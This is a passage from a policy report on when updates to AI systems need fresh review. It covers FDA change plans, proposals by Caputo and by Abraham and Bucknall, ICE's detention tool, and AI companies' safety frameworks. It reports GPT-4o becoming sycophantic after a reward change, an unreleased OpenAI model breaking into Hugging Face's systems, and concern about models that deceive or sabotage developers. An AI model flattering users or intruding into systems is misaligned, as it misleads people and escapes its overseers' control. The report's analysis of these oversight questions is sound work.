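The new function for collapsed lungs is just as accurate as the approved one for feeding tubes, but it needs a submission because the plan did not include it. The plan included the change to the ventilator software, but that change also needs a submission because the manufacturer could not test it as agreed. An overseer can tell that both changes need submissions without deciding whether the new function is useful or the replacement standard is better.

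### Deviations, amendments and records

The FDA treats any failure to follow the plan as a deviation, whatever the motive and even if the manufacturer could not follow it. Leaving out a planned change, or choosing to send a new submission instead, does not count as a deviation. A deviation generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal terms for products that a company may not sell, and the FDA can respond with measures such as seizure or an injunction. The FDA strongly encourages a manufacturer that considers a deviation insignificant to discuss it with the agency's reviewers.

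A manufacturer that wants to widen its plan usually needs a new marketing submission, and the FDA must authorise the new plan before the manufacturer uses it. The agency recommends including a summary of the edits and, where practicable, a marked-up copy. It focuses its review on whatever has changed most. The manufacturer should also summarise the updates it has already made under the old plan so that the FDA understands the current device, but the FDA does not intend to review again whether those updates were adequate.

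If another company uses the device as its predicate, it must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, before any changes were made under the plan. An updated version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. This prevents a series of updates that the FDA never examined from becoming the standard for other companies' devices.

Manufacturers must document each change and its approval in their quality system, the procedures and records that the FDA requires of device makers. The rules cited in the guidance require them to keep these records for the expected life of the device, and for at least two years after releasing it for sale. If the device must carry a unique device identifier, a new version needs a new one, which helps an investigator connect a complaint with the version involved.

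The FDA recommends that manufacturers state on the label that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan. After an update, they should describe on the label what changed, the data and tests behind the change, and how the device now performs. They should not include planned changes they have not yet made, because users might think the device already has them. Public summaries of the authorisation should cover the planned changes, the testing methods and the performance requirements, but manufacturers can leave out trade secrets.

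### The incentive to write a broad plan

With a plan, the manufacturer compares a change with a written description instead of having to judge whether the change is big enough to matter, so two people assessing the same change are more likely to agree. But the manufacturer writes the description, and has the same reason to make it broad as a provider writing its first assessment under the AI Act.

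The FDA limits how broad a plan can be mainly when it reviews the plan. It recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test and linked to a test in the protocol. Each change must keep the device within its intended use and, in general, within its stated indications (the conditions and patients it is for). Broader plans may need more comprehensive testing. For automatic updates, the agency suggests explicit limits on how far the device may change. If a manufacturer cannot correct the weaknesses in its plan, the FDA can authorise the device if the manufacturer withdraws the plan. The guidance sets no maximum number of changes, so individual reviewers have considerable discretion.

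*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) calls the description "the model may be fine-tuned" too vague and proposes that a manufacturer specify the technique, its purpose, the data required, how long the change will last, how much of the model it affects and the type of model. A plan might then allow only fine-tuning that adjusts a small share of the weights, using at least 200 labelled examples, to specialise the model for a task.

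This would help an auditor check whether the engineers did what they said they would, but it would do little to limit how the model behaves afterwards. That limit has to come from the pass marks, which the manufacturer states separately under this scheme.

Some developers use a language model as a "judge" to grade a medical system's answers, and may use its grades to choose between possible updates. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on these plans calls for justified reference standards and separate test data, but sets no validation thresholds for such judges. If a manufacturer uses the same judge to select an update and then to test it, the update may score well partly because it fits the judge's errors. The paper proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of any update they select this way under a plan.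 An FDA discussion paper from 2026 extends the agency's expectation of independent adjudicators to language models, but does not specify what evidence such an update needs.

### How manufacturers have used the plans

Most AI devices do not have a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 plans among the 168 AI devices that the FDA cleared or approved in 2024, or 16.7%. Fifteen of the 28 were for radiology devices. The FDA finalised its guidance only in December of that year, which may partly explain the low figure. But Patryk Dabek and colleagues also found that most manufacturers were not using plans, which their research letter in JAMA Health Forum calls a "missed opportunity" (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*).

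A count of plans does not show how specific they are or how often manufacturers have used them to update a device. It can also be hard to check an update's effect on particular groups of patients from the public summaries. Only 26 of the 168 devices from 2024 had summaries that reported race or ethnicity, so an outsider would often have no earlier figures for comparison.

Detailed results have been published for an update to Fibresolve, which analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised version 1 in 2024, together with a plan for updating it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how the manufacturer, IMVARIA, developed version 2 under that plan. The company combined the original neural network's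 output with that of a second network, which has a different design and also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If this information is missing, the device uses version 1.

Many engineers would call this a big change, but the plan allowed it because the FDA had accepted this kind of change in advance, along with a method for testing it.

The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 2 identified 37 of the 83, and version 1 identified 34. Of the 217 patients without the disease, version 2 correctly cleared 191 and version 1 cleared 188. These differences are too small to show that version 2 is better, but the plan required only that it not be much worse. Allowing for uncertainty, neither the share of sick patients identified nor the share of other patients cleared could fall by more than 10 percentage points. The share of sick patients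 identified rose by an estimated 3.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to +9.1, so version 2 passed easily.

A margin of 10 points is generous for a device that originally identified 41% of the sick patients. With similar uncertainty, a version that identified about four fewer patients than version 1 could also have stayed within the margin. But the plan also required version 2 to meet the original device's targets, which a noticeably worse version might have missed.

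As with the invented hospital, the totals hide some changes for individual patients. Each version flagged 63 people as having the disease, but the published figures imply that ten patients got a different result from the new version, with five newly flagged and five no longer flagged.

IMVARIA had already used these 300 patients to validate version 1. Using them again makes the comparison between versions more precise, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report that none of them were in the training data. But the company already knew how version 1 had performed on this group. The records also date from 2005 to 2018, so the test gives limited information about patients today. The FDA asks manufacturers about both reusing test data and replacing old data. Several of the researchers work for IMVARIA. The company keeps the full design and training procedure confidential, so outsiders can check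 the arithmetic but would need the company's help to repeat the test.

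## Proposed tests based on what an update does

Under an FDA change plan, a manufacturer compares an update with a description it wrote earlier. Most AI systems have no such description, and their first reviewers could not have foreseen every way the systems might change. Two proposals from 2026, neither of which is law, therefore start from how the updated system behaves. One is for US government agencies and the other is for companies that sell access to large models over the internet.

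### Changing a rule without changing its text

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Nicholas Caputo of Johns Hopkins University argues that an agency can in effect amend a rule by updating the model that applies it. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) usually requires US federal agencies to make or amend binding rules through "notice and comment", in which the agency publishes a proposal, takes comments from the public and explains its final decision. But if officials apply a rule with a model, an engineer can change who qualifies for a benefit by retraining the model, without editing the rule's text.

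A hypothetical rule in *Machine Rulemaking* (2025), a note in the Harvard Law Review, shows how this could happen. The Social Security Administration trains a model on past disability claims and adopts a rule that sends every new claim to it. The model approves claims that are very likely to succeed and puts very unlikely ones on a slower track. Suppose the agency later retrains the model, and it starts sending most chronic pain claims to the slower track. The rule's text would be unchanged, but people with chronic pain would face a different standard.

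The note argues that an agency could probably satisfy a court by describing the model's design, training and testing when it adopts the rule. Because that description can still leave the public unable to understand or challenge the decision, the note favours more scrutiny after a rule is final, which is also when updates happen.

Something similar has happened with simpler software. Since 2013, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a scoring tool to recommend whether to detain people it arrests while their deportation cases proceed. The law requires officers to decide many of these cases individually. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) traces the tool's versions. It could originally recommend release, detention with the chance of bond, detention without bond, or a decision by a supervisor. ICE removed the bond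 recommendation in February 2015 and the release recommendation in June 2017, in version 6.4.

The law on case-by-case decisions had not changed. The Department of Homeland Security said it had removed "release" to align the agency's processes with an executive order, according to the ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. *The Human Factor* studied 1.4 million ICE cases decided under 19 successive versions of the algorithm between 2012 and 2016. It argues, much as Caputo does, that editing the algorithm changed the formal rules.

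In *Velesaca v. Decker* (2020), a lawsuit over detention in New York, Judge Alvin Hellerstein quotes release figures from before and after version 6.4. Among people the tool rated as a low danger and a low flight risk, ICE's New York office released 348 of 874 (about 40%) before the change and 9 of 322 (about 3%) after it.

The update does not explain the whole fall, because Koulish and Evans found that supervisors were already rejecting the tool's advice more often. For people who posed a low risk to public safety, the rejection rate rose from about 15% in February 2017 to almost 40% in May, then dropped when version 6.4 arrived. The new version mostly agreed with what the staff were already doing. Koulish and Evans report in *Manipulating Risk* (2020) that the agency had also changed earlier versions to reduce such disagreements. An agency that judges a tool by how often its staff agree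 with it could therefore record version 6.4 as an improvement.

### Caputo's four factors

Caputo would call an update a "material model change" if it significantly affects outcomes, reasoning or the people the system is used on. He lists four factors to guide the decision.

One proposed test is based on changes in outcomes, such as the share of disability applications approved or how approvals are distributed among protected groups. The agency would set a threshold in advance, and a shift above it would presumptively require more process. If the threshold were 2 percentage points, an update that lowered the approval rate from 40% to 37% would exceed it, even if the agency believed the new decisions were more accurate.

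The reasoning factor covers changes in how a model reaches decisions, which may not show up in aggregate results. In Caputo's example, a model that relied heavily on a claimant's work history relies on medical evidence after retraining. The approval rate may stay the same, but claimants need to know about the change because they should now submit different evidence. Caputo suggests running a fixed set of test cases through both versions and using interpretability tools to see whether the activity inside the network has changed. But almost any retraining changes that activity somewhat, and a difference alone would not show which facts now matter. A simpler check is to remove the medical report from a test file and see how much each version's decision changes.

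An update can also affect populations differently, for example by improving accuracy overall while reducing it for one demographic group. Caputo's remaining factor is architecture, since replacing a model's basic design might deserve more scrutiny than retraining it. This factor concerns how engineers made the change, and a new design could in principle decide every case as the old one did, so it is probably best understood as a warning that earlier test results may not reliably predict the new system's behaviour.

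After a material change, the agency would have to update its documentation of the system, give notice and explain the expected impact. These duties would grow with the significance of the change. They are lighter than notice and comment, which can be very slow. Caputo mentions an agency that took three years and processed 700,000 comments to change one number in an air quality standard.

But Caputo also writes that when an update materially alters the standard an agency applies, "the APA's existing amendment process should apply". For many binding rules, that means notice and comment. He does not specify how large a change must be to require the full process instead of a notice. An agency facing a possible three-year delay would have a strong reason to argue that its update was just too small to require it.

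### The legal argument for the test

Caputo's main analogy is with the "logical outgrowth" test. Agencies often change a proposed rule after reading the comments, and courts allow this if the final rule is a logical outgrowth of the proposal. If the affected people could not have anticipated the final version, the agency must let them comment again. Caputo would treat a model update similarly, because people had a chance to object to a rule as one version of a model applied it, and a later version may apply it in a way they could not have expected.

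The analogy is useful because it focuses on what affected people could foresee rather than on how much work the engineers did. But it is not exact, because courts use the logical outgrowth test to compare two texts from a single rulemaking, whereas an update may come years later and leave no text to compare. An agency could also announce yearly retraining at the start, then argue that everyone could foresee the results, as with the EU's definition of a substantial modification.

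The Supreme Court's decision in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) is a harder problem. Without taking comments first, the Labor Department had reversed its view on whether mortgage-loan officers were entitled to overtime pay. The Court allowed this because the department's view was an "interpretive rule", a statement of how an agency reads existing law. The APA does not require notice and comment to issue or change such rules, and courts may not add procedures that the APA leaves out. An agency could argue that a model update is likewise only a new way of applying an unchanged rule.

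Caputo replies that his test would not create a new procedure for updates. If an update materially alters the standard in use, he argues, the agency has amended its rule, and the APA already has a procedure for amendments.

This reply works best when the agency made the original rule through notice and comment, as the Social Security Administration would in the hypothetical case, and less well when the agency introduced its tool through internal guidance. The Court reasoned in *Perez* that an agency must use the same procedure to amend a rule as it used to issue the rule, so an agency that didn't have to seek public comment to adopt the tool probably wouldn't have to seek it to change the tool. Congress could close this gap by writing the test into law.

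The New York plaintiffs did not depend on such a test, because they could also argue that ICE was failing to make the individual decisions the law required. Hellerstein granted a preliminary injunction in March 2020. The parties settled two years later, and PoliticsNY's *Bronx Defenders Secure Settlement with ICE to End Its Secret Practice* (2022) reports that the settlement secured a fair release assessment for everyone ICE arrested.

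### Three triggers for hosted models

Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to replace vague phrases such as "material change" with three triggers, each for a different duty. Their proposal applies most directly to companies that run their own models and sell access to them.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | Benchmark scores move past a threshold, refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety tests, or the model gains a dangerous ability it lacked | Evaluate the model again in full, and possibly reconsider who counts as its provider under the EU AI Act |
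| Behavioural drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move past a calibrated threshold | Update the model's documentation |
| Changed component | The company changes a system prompt, classifier, retrieval system, routing policy, tool, computing budget or tokenizer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

To measure drift, a tester can send the same prompts to both versions of the model, convert each answer into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and compare the two sets of embeddings. The tester can also check whether the model now follows a required output format more or less often. These measurements can show that behaviour has changed, but not whether it has improved or worsened, which may be why drift leads only to new documentation.

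Abraham and Bucknall describe their numerical thresholds as illustrative and expect companies and regulators to negotiate the real ones. Suppose an update lowers the share of dangerous requests a model refuses in a safety test from 97% to 93%. The company would have to evaluate the whole model again if the threshold were 3 percentage points, but not if it were 5.

The component trigger requires no measurement, so a company can apply it before anyone knows what the change does. It would have covered the line in Anthropic's system prompt that passed the company's own tests. Disclosure would have given customers who noticed worse results a possible cause and the date it was introduced, though it would not by itself have shown that the line did harm.

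Other researchers have asked for tests of this kind but have not developed them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls for a framework that would extend the EU's compute threshold to changes in the behaviour of a whole system, and for assessors who are competent in the statistics of detecting such changes. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) calls for a process to determine when a change to an AI agent after release requires a new evaluation.

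### The hospital's data refresh under both tests

Suppose the invented hospital belonged to a federal agency, so that Caputo's test applied to the vendor's data refresh. Both versions of the message sorter have the same architecture and mark 80 of 1,000 test messages as urgent, so a threshold on the urgent rate would not catch the change. But the new version's reasoning has changed, because it no longer counts dizziness after a change of medicine as a reason for urgency and now counts a delayed appointment as one. The update also leaves one group of patients worse off while measured accuracy rises. This may count as a population effect, although Caputo's own example concerns a demographic group. The agency would probably have to give notice and explain the change.

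Abraham and Bucknall's triggers, adapted to the same system, might require much less. Measured accuracy rose by one percentage point, which is unlikely to pass a capability threshold. Safety tests would also miss the change if, like the vendor's own tests, they treated the nurses' decisions as correct. The component trigger would not apply because it covers the parts around a model, and the vendor changed only the model's weights.

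That leaves drift. The two versions disagree on 3% of the messages (30 of 1,000). To set the threshold, the vendor could retrain the old model several times on its old data and see how much the results vary by chance. A 3% difference would stand out if the retrained models usually differed on 1% of messages, but not if they usually differed on 4%. Even if the refresh exceeded the threshold, the vendor would only have to update its documentation, and nobody would have to review the sorter again.

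The tests can also disagree in the other direction. If the vendor added a component that looked up each patient's prescriptions, but the sorter still put every test message in the same pile for the same reasons, Abraham and Bucknall would require disclosure. Caputo's factors would give little reason to call the change material, though he would want the agency to record it in a change log.

For this refresh, Caputo's test gives the better answer, because the danger lay in why the sorter marked messages as urgent. But someone would have to think to check messages about dizziness, and the vendor had no reason to. With Abraham and Bucknall's drift trigger, a reviewer who read the 30 messages on which the versions disagreed could find the problem without knowing in advance what to look for.

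### Choosing and gaming the thresholds

Any test of effects depends on which effects someone chooses to measure. If messages about dizziness after a change of medicine make up 1% of all messages, a sorter that misses them all loses at most one percentage point of accuracy, so a threshold of 2 points would never catch the failure. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that their system depends on value judgements about which behaviours matter and how to calibrate drift, but do not try to settle them.

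Caputo has a partial answer for public agencies. He warns of "value laundering", in which officials hide a political choice inside a technical system and then blame the system for the result. To prevent this, an agency would have to explain in its public record how it decided which errors to tolerate and how much weight to give each factor. An outside body, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could help determine which evaluations a particular system needs. The choice would still be debatable, but people could see who made it and challenge it before an update arrived.

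Once a threshold is known, developers can aim to stay under it. An agency that is not allowed to change its approval rate by more than 2 points could stay within the limit by rejecting many more claims of one kind and approving more of another. The hospital's refresh made this kind of swap by accident. Abraham and Bucknall expect that companies may optimise for the official tests while their models drift in ways the tests don't measure. They suggest changing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders access to non-public tests, but accept that this would reduce the problem without removing it.

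Both remedies have practical problems. If the tests change, last year's scores can't be used for comparison, so the developer must keep the baseline version running and test it again beside the new one. Non-public tests are hard to keep secret from a company that hosts its own model, because it receives every prompt. Outsiders also need permission to test, and some companies' terms of service restrict such testing. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the company within a set period.

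Publishing exact thresholds makes a test's results easier to predict but also makes the test easier to game. Lawyers distinguish between a rule, such as a speed limit, and a standard, such as a duty to drive carefully. The EU's compute threshold works like a rule, but Caputo writes that materiality has to be a standard. Under a standard, an agency would have to build and test an update before it knew whether the update was material, and a court might disagree with the agency years later.

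Caputo would reduce this uncertainty with two presumptions. Thresholds set in advance would determine which changes are presumed to need more process. Courts would presume that the technical side of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency had followed a defined audit procedure, though a challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw. Numerical thresholds backed by a general standard are probably the best available combination. A developer would know that exceeding a threshold means review, but could not treat staying under every threshold as proof that nothing important had changed.

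The scheme works only if testing is cheap enough, because developers must test even trivial updates to find out whether they are trivial. Caputo expects costs to fall as agencies reuse and automate their audits. He says he would be proved wrong if the cost of an audit grew in proportion to the complexity of the system, because the scheme would then fail and become another layer of paperwork.

### Honest errors and evasion

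An overseer applying an effect test does not have to prove a motive or a hidden policy. In the New York case, ICE denied that it had a policy of refusing release. A senior official stated that officers considered each person individually, and that most of the people the office arrested had criminal convictions or pending charges. The plaintiffs had to infer a policy largely from release figures. Under Caputo's test, the agency would have owed the public an explanation of version 6.4 whether or not it had such a policy, because the tool could no longer recommend release.

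The disadvantage is that an honest mistake and a deliberate evasion have the same consequence. If an overseer who finds a mislabelled update can only order the review the developer should have done anyway, a developer loses little by trying to avoid it. Suppose a review costs $1 million and the overseer catches one mislabelled update in five. A company that mislabels an update then pays $200,000 on average instead of $1 million. To remove that advantage, the overseer would need to add a fine of at least $4 million for each mislabelled update it catches. But a fine of that size for every wrong label would also punish engineers who had honestly misjudged a change, and might discourage companies from releasing useful updates.

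One solution is to use effects to decide whether an update needs review, and motive to decide on punishment. The EU AI Act already takes a similar approach to classifying systems as high-risk. If authorities overrule a provider's decision that its system is not high-risk, the provider must bring the system into compliance, whatever its reasons for the decision. Under the Act's *Article 80*, as adopted in 2024, the provider also faces fines if authorities establish that it misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the high-risk requirements.

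That clause covers a system's risk class and does not mention how updates are classified. A provider that deliberately labels a substantial modification as routine may breach other duties, but Article 80 contains no separate penalty for the mislabelling. None of the other rules and proposals discussed so far, including those of Caputo and of Abraham and Bucknall, has a clause against deliberately mislabelling updates either. California's ban on false statements about safety frameworks comes close, but only where a framework is specific about updates.

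A clause modelled on Article 80 would require proof of purpose, which an effect test avoids. US tax law offers a way around this difficulty by tying the size of a penalty to disclosure. A taxpayer who underpays through a transaction with no real economic substance generally owes a penalty of 20% of the underpayment, or 40% if they did not adequately disclose the relevant facts. A regulator could similarly impose a small penalty on a developer that mislabelled an update but handed over all its test results, and a much larger one on a developer that withheld them. It is easier to establish whether a company disclosed a test result than why it chose a label.

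## How AI companies classify and review their own updates

The tests that Caputo and Abraham and Bucknall want are still proposals, so developers of general-purpose models mostly apply tests they wrote themselves. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each publish a safety framework for checking their most capable models for catastrophic risks. Each framework has a short rule about when the company must repeat those checks on a changed model.

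### What sends a changed model back for full evaluation

Google has the most explicit rule. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google carries out a "critical capability assessment" before it first releases a new frontier model to the public. Staff test how close the model is to being able to contribute to severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Google repeats the assessment for a later version only if it considers that version a "substantial modification". The AI Act also uses this phrase, but Google defines it differently. The new version must have meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and Google must believe that this increase could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks.

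Staff run a lighter check after post-training, the later training that shapes how a model answers. They consider the new version's size, origin, input types and general benchmark scores, and they may add short automated tests for dangerous capabilities. They compare it with the last version that went through the full assessment. This is a sensible baseline, because a developer that compared each version only with the one before could miss a large change made in small steps.

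OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed in a report on its safeguards. Its examples include a significant change in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, and an incremental update "with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Covered models go through automated tests. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the results and can ask for deeper research. It also decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear.

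OpenAI's rule for incremental updates depends on some earlier, lighter test, because nobody can know that an increase in capability is unexpectedly large without measuring it or noticing it in use. A footnote makes this test more important. It ordinarily exempts models that OpenAI fine-tunes, distils or quantizes from one it has judged to be below the "High" threshold from additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly.

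OpenAI describes lighter tests in a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which it published in May to explain how it meets Californian and EU rules. The company "may from time to time" run "lighter-touch" evaluations at certain points, including when it releases an updated model. Because this wording makes the tests optional, an overseer could not use it to show that OpenAI had skipped a required test.

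Under the policy it adopted in October 2024, Anthropic planned a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better training methods) or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. A similar rule, with a 30-day deadline, covers models that are used only inside the company and could pose significantly greater risks.

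| Company | What brings a changed model back | Who decides | What happens to other updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | It is "significantly more capable" than any model whose risks the company has analysed publicly | The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and approves Risk Reports with the chief executive | The next regular Risk Report covers the models then in public use |
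| Google | It is more capable, and this could undermine the reasons for accepting its risks | Google does not name the body | Google relies on the cheaper check after post-training |
| OpenAI | It could plausibly reach a capability threshold that existing safeguards do not address | The Safety Advisory Group, in doubtful cases | OpenAI may run lighter evaluations |

A fixed interval is easier to enforce than a judgement about significance. Anthropic (2026) admits in its log of policy changes that in 2024 it finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month interval had ended. It could discover the delay by counting days, whereas an outsider has no similarly simple way to check whether a new model is "significantly more capable". But Anthropic moved to a six-month interval because it found that the three-month one made teams prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones. The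 regular Risk Reports keep some of the advantage of a fixed date, since a public model comes up for review at least twice a year regardless of how staff have labelled its updates.

Outsiders can do little to check these decisions. A commentary on Google's policy, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls its governance section thin and criticises its reliance on internal judgement. Anthropic plans to commission an outside review about once a year, but the reviewer will check whether the company followed its procedures, not judge the outcomes. The reviewer could confirm that a report came out on time, but probably not that Anthropic was right to call an update minor.

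### Dangerous capabilities and ordinary behaviour

All three companies make capability the main trigger for re-evaluation. OpenAI's framework concerns "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. If fine-tuning made a chatbot agree with people's mistaken beliefs about their medicines, the model would be no more capable in any of these areas, and probably none of the three companies' rules would require a new evaluation. That is reasonable for policies about catastrophes, but it means a company can truthfully report that an update needed no re-evaluation under its framework even when the model's ordinary behaviour has changed a great deal.

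The focus on capability may also leave a gap in the review of catastrophic risks. Suppose a new version of a model knows no more about weapons than the old one but refuses fewer dangerous requests. If Google accepted the old version's risks partly because of those refusals, the update weakens its reasons for doing so. Yet the update does not clearly meet Google's definition of a substantial modification, which begins with an increase in capability. The EU's Code of Practice is broader because it also covers changes in what a model tends to do. Google might still catch the problem later, since it allows for revising its assessments after monitoring a released model.

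Anthropic's regular reports cover more than its trigger does, including tests of how models behave as well as what they can do. Anthropic also promises to keep the safeguards it describes in a report or to disclose noteworthy changes, generally in the next report. An update that weakened a filter should therefore appear in a Risk Report, though perhaps months after users received it.

OpenAI has been changing its procedures since July 2026, when one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. No new version seems to have appeared by early December. In September, OpenAI still used the existing framework in *Path to Astra* when it rated a model "Critical" for cybersecurity for the first time. Later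 that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before it moves to the public. The company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra, whose version number suggests an incremental release, because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. A retrained model would presumably go through both reviews again, but a new system prompt or filter for a model already in public use might not, because it doesn't widen access to the model.

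### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of a company's update review involved the ordinary behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In a year, OpenAI released five major updates to the model in ChatGPT, focused on personality and helpfulness. The April 2025 update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. OpenAI later wrote that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

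OpenAI trains its models partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, software scores them with several "reward signals", and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

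Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the software scores each answer for quality and for user approval. A frank answer gets 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total score, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. One proposed change raises that share to 30%, and the frank answer still wins, by 0.71 to 0.69. A second change would also raise the share from 20% to 30% on its own, so it looks equally harmless. With both changes, approval makes up 40%, and the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

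The combined update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The A/B test was weak evidence, because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn. A model that had learned to please people would probably do well on the test.

None of the tests in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy, although the company had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Staff also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a release.

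The experienced staff who talked to the model before launch came closer to finding the problem. Some were concerned about its tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these few people's impressions against the update's good results and chose to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

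This account comes from OpenAI, but much of it is unflattering to the company, which makes it more credible. Nothing in it suggests that anyone called the update subtle to avoid a review. The update went through the ordinary stages of an approved update channel and still changed behaviour that OpenAI cared about. A more serious label might not have helped, because OpenAI's extra checks for frontier models mostly concern severe harm. OpenAI lacked a test for the behaviour that changed and a rule that let worried testers stop a release.

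OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with behaviour, such as deception or personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce both subtle and major updates, along with their known limitations.

OpenAI has published results from a sycophancy test. Its August 2025 safety report for GPT-5 gives a score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. These figures do not show whether a bad score would stop a release. The promise to block launches over ordinary behaviour does not appear in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The framework describes the company's approach to manipulation as "exploratory".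 An overseer who wanted to hold OpenAI to its promise would have to rely on the 2025 blog post.

### A prompt change that skipped review

On May 14, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began answering unrelated posts on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change bypassed the company's code review for prompts, so better tests would not have prevented the incident. xAI did not publicly name the person responsible.

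The company promised additional checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where anyone can compare revisions and ask about changes the company has not announced.

A published prompt doesn't show changes to the model's weights, and it helps only if it matches the instructions in use. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages, which xAI traced to an update in separate code that fed instructions to the bot. The update made outdated instructions active for about 16 hours. Someone who read only the latest approved prompt could have missed the change.

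### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A company can also follow its update procedure and still face a dispute about what its own rule means. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that this level required. These safeguards protect against a misaligned model, which might deceive its developers or sabotage their work. The group argued that OpenAI had therefore broken California's SB 53.

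The dispute is about how to read a table in the framework. One column lists the safeguards for each level. For High cybersecurity capability, OpenAI included safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment, with no further condition. In the column beside it, which describes the risk, OpenAI refers to models that could evade its controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI argues that the safeguards are necessary only for a model that also has this autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated it. The Midas Project argues that a High cybersecurity rating is enough to require the safeguards.

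The text seems to favour the Midas Project's reading, because OpenAI put the words about autonomy in the description of the risk and left them out of the list of safeguards. A second table requires a report on misalignment safeguards "if a model has High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories". This also supports the group's reading, but less clearly, because the sentence is in a row about long-range autonomy and might apply only to models that have it.

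OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It relied on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the new one.

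It is reasonable to object to the timing of the clarification, because OpenAI interpreted its rule in a document about the model whose treatment depended on that interpretation. Anthropic dealt with a similar problem differently in April 2026. Readers had noticed that its threshold for AI "doubling the rate of progress" could refer either to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity. Anthropic revised the policy itself to specify capabilities, and recorded the change.

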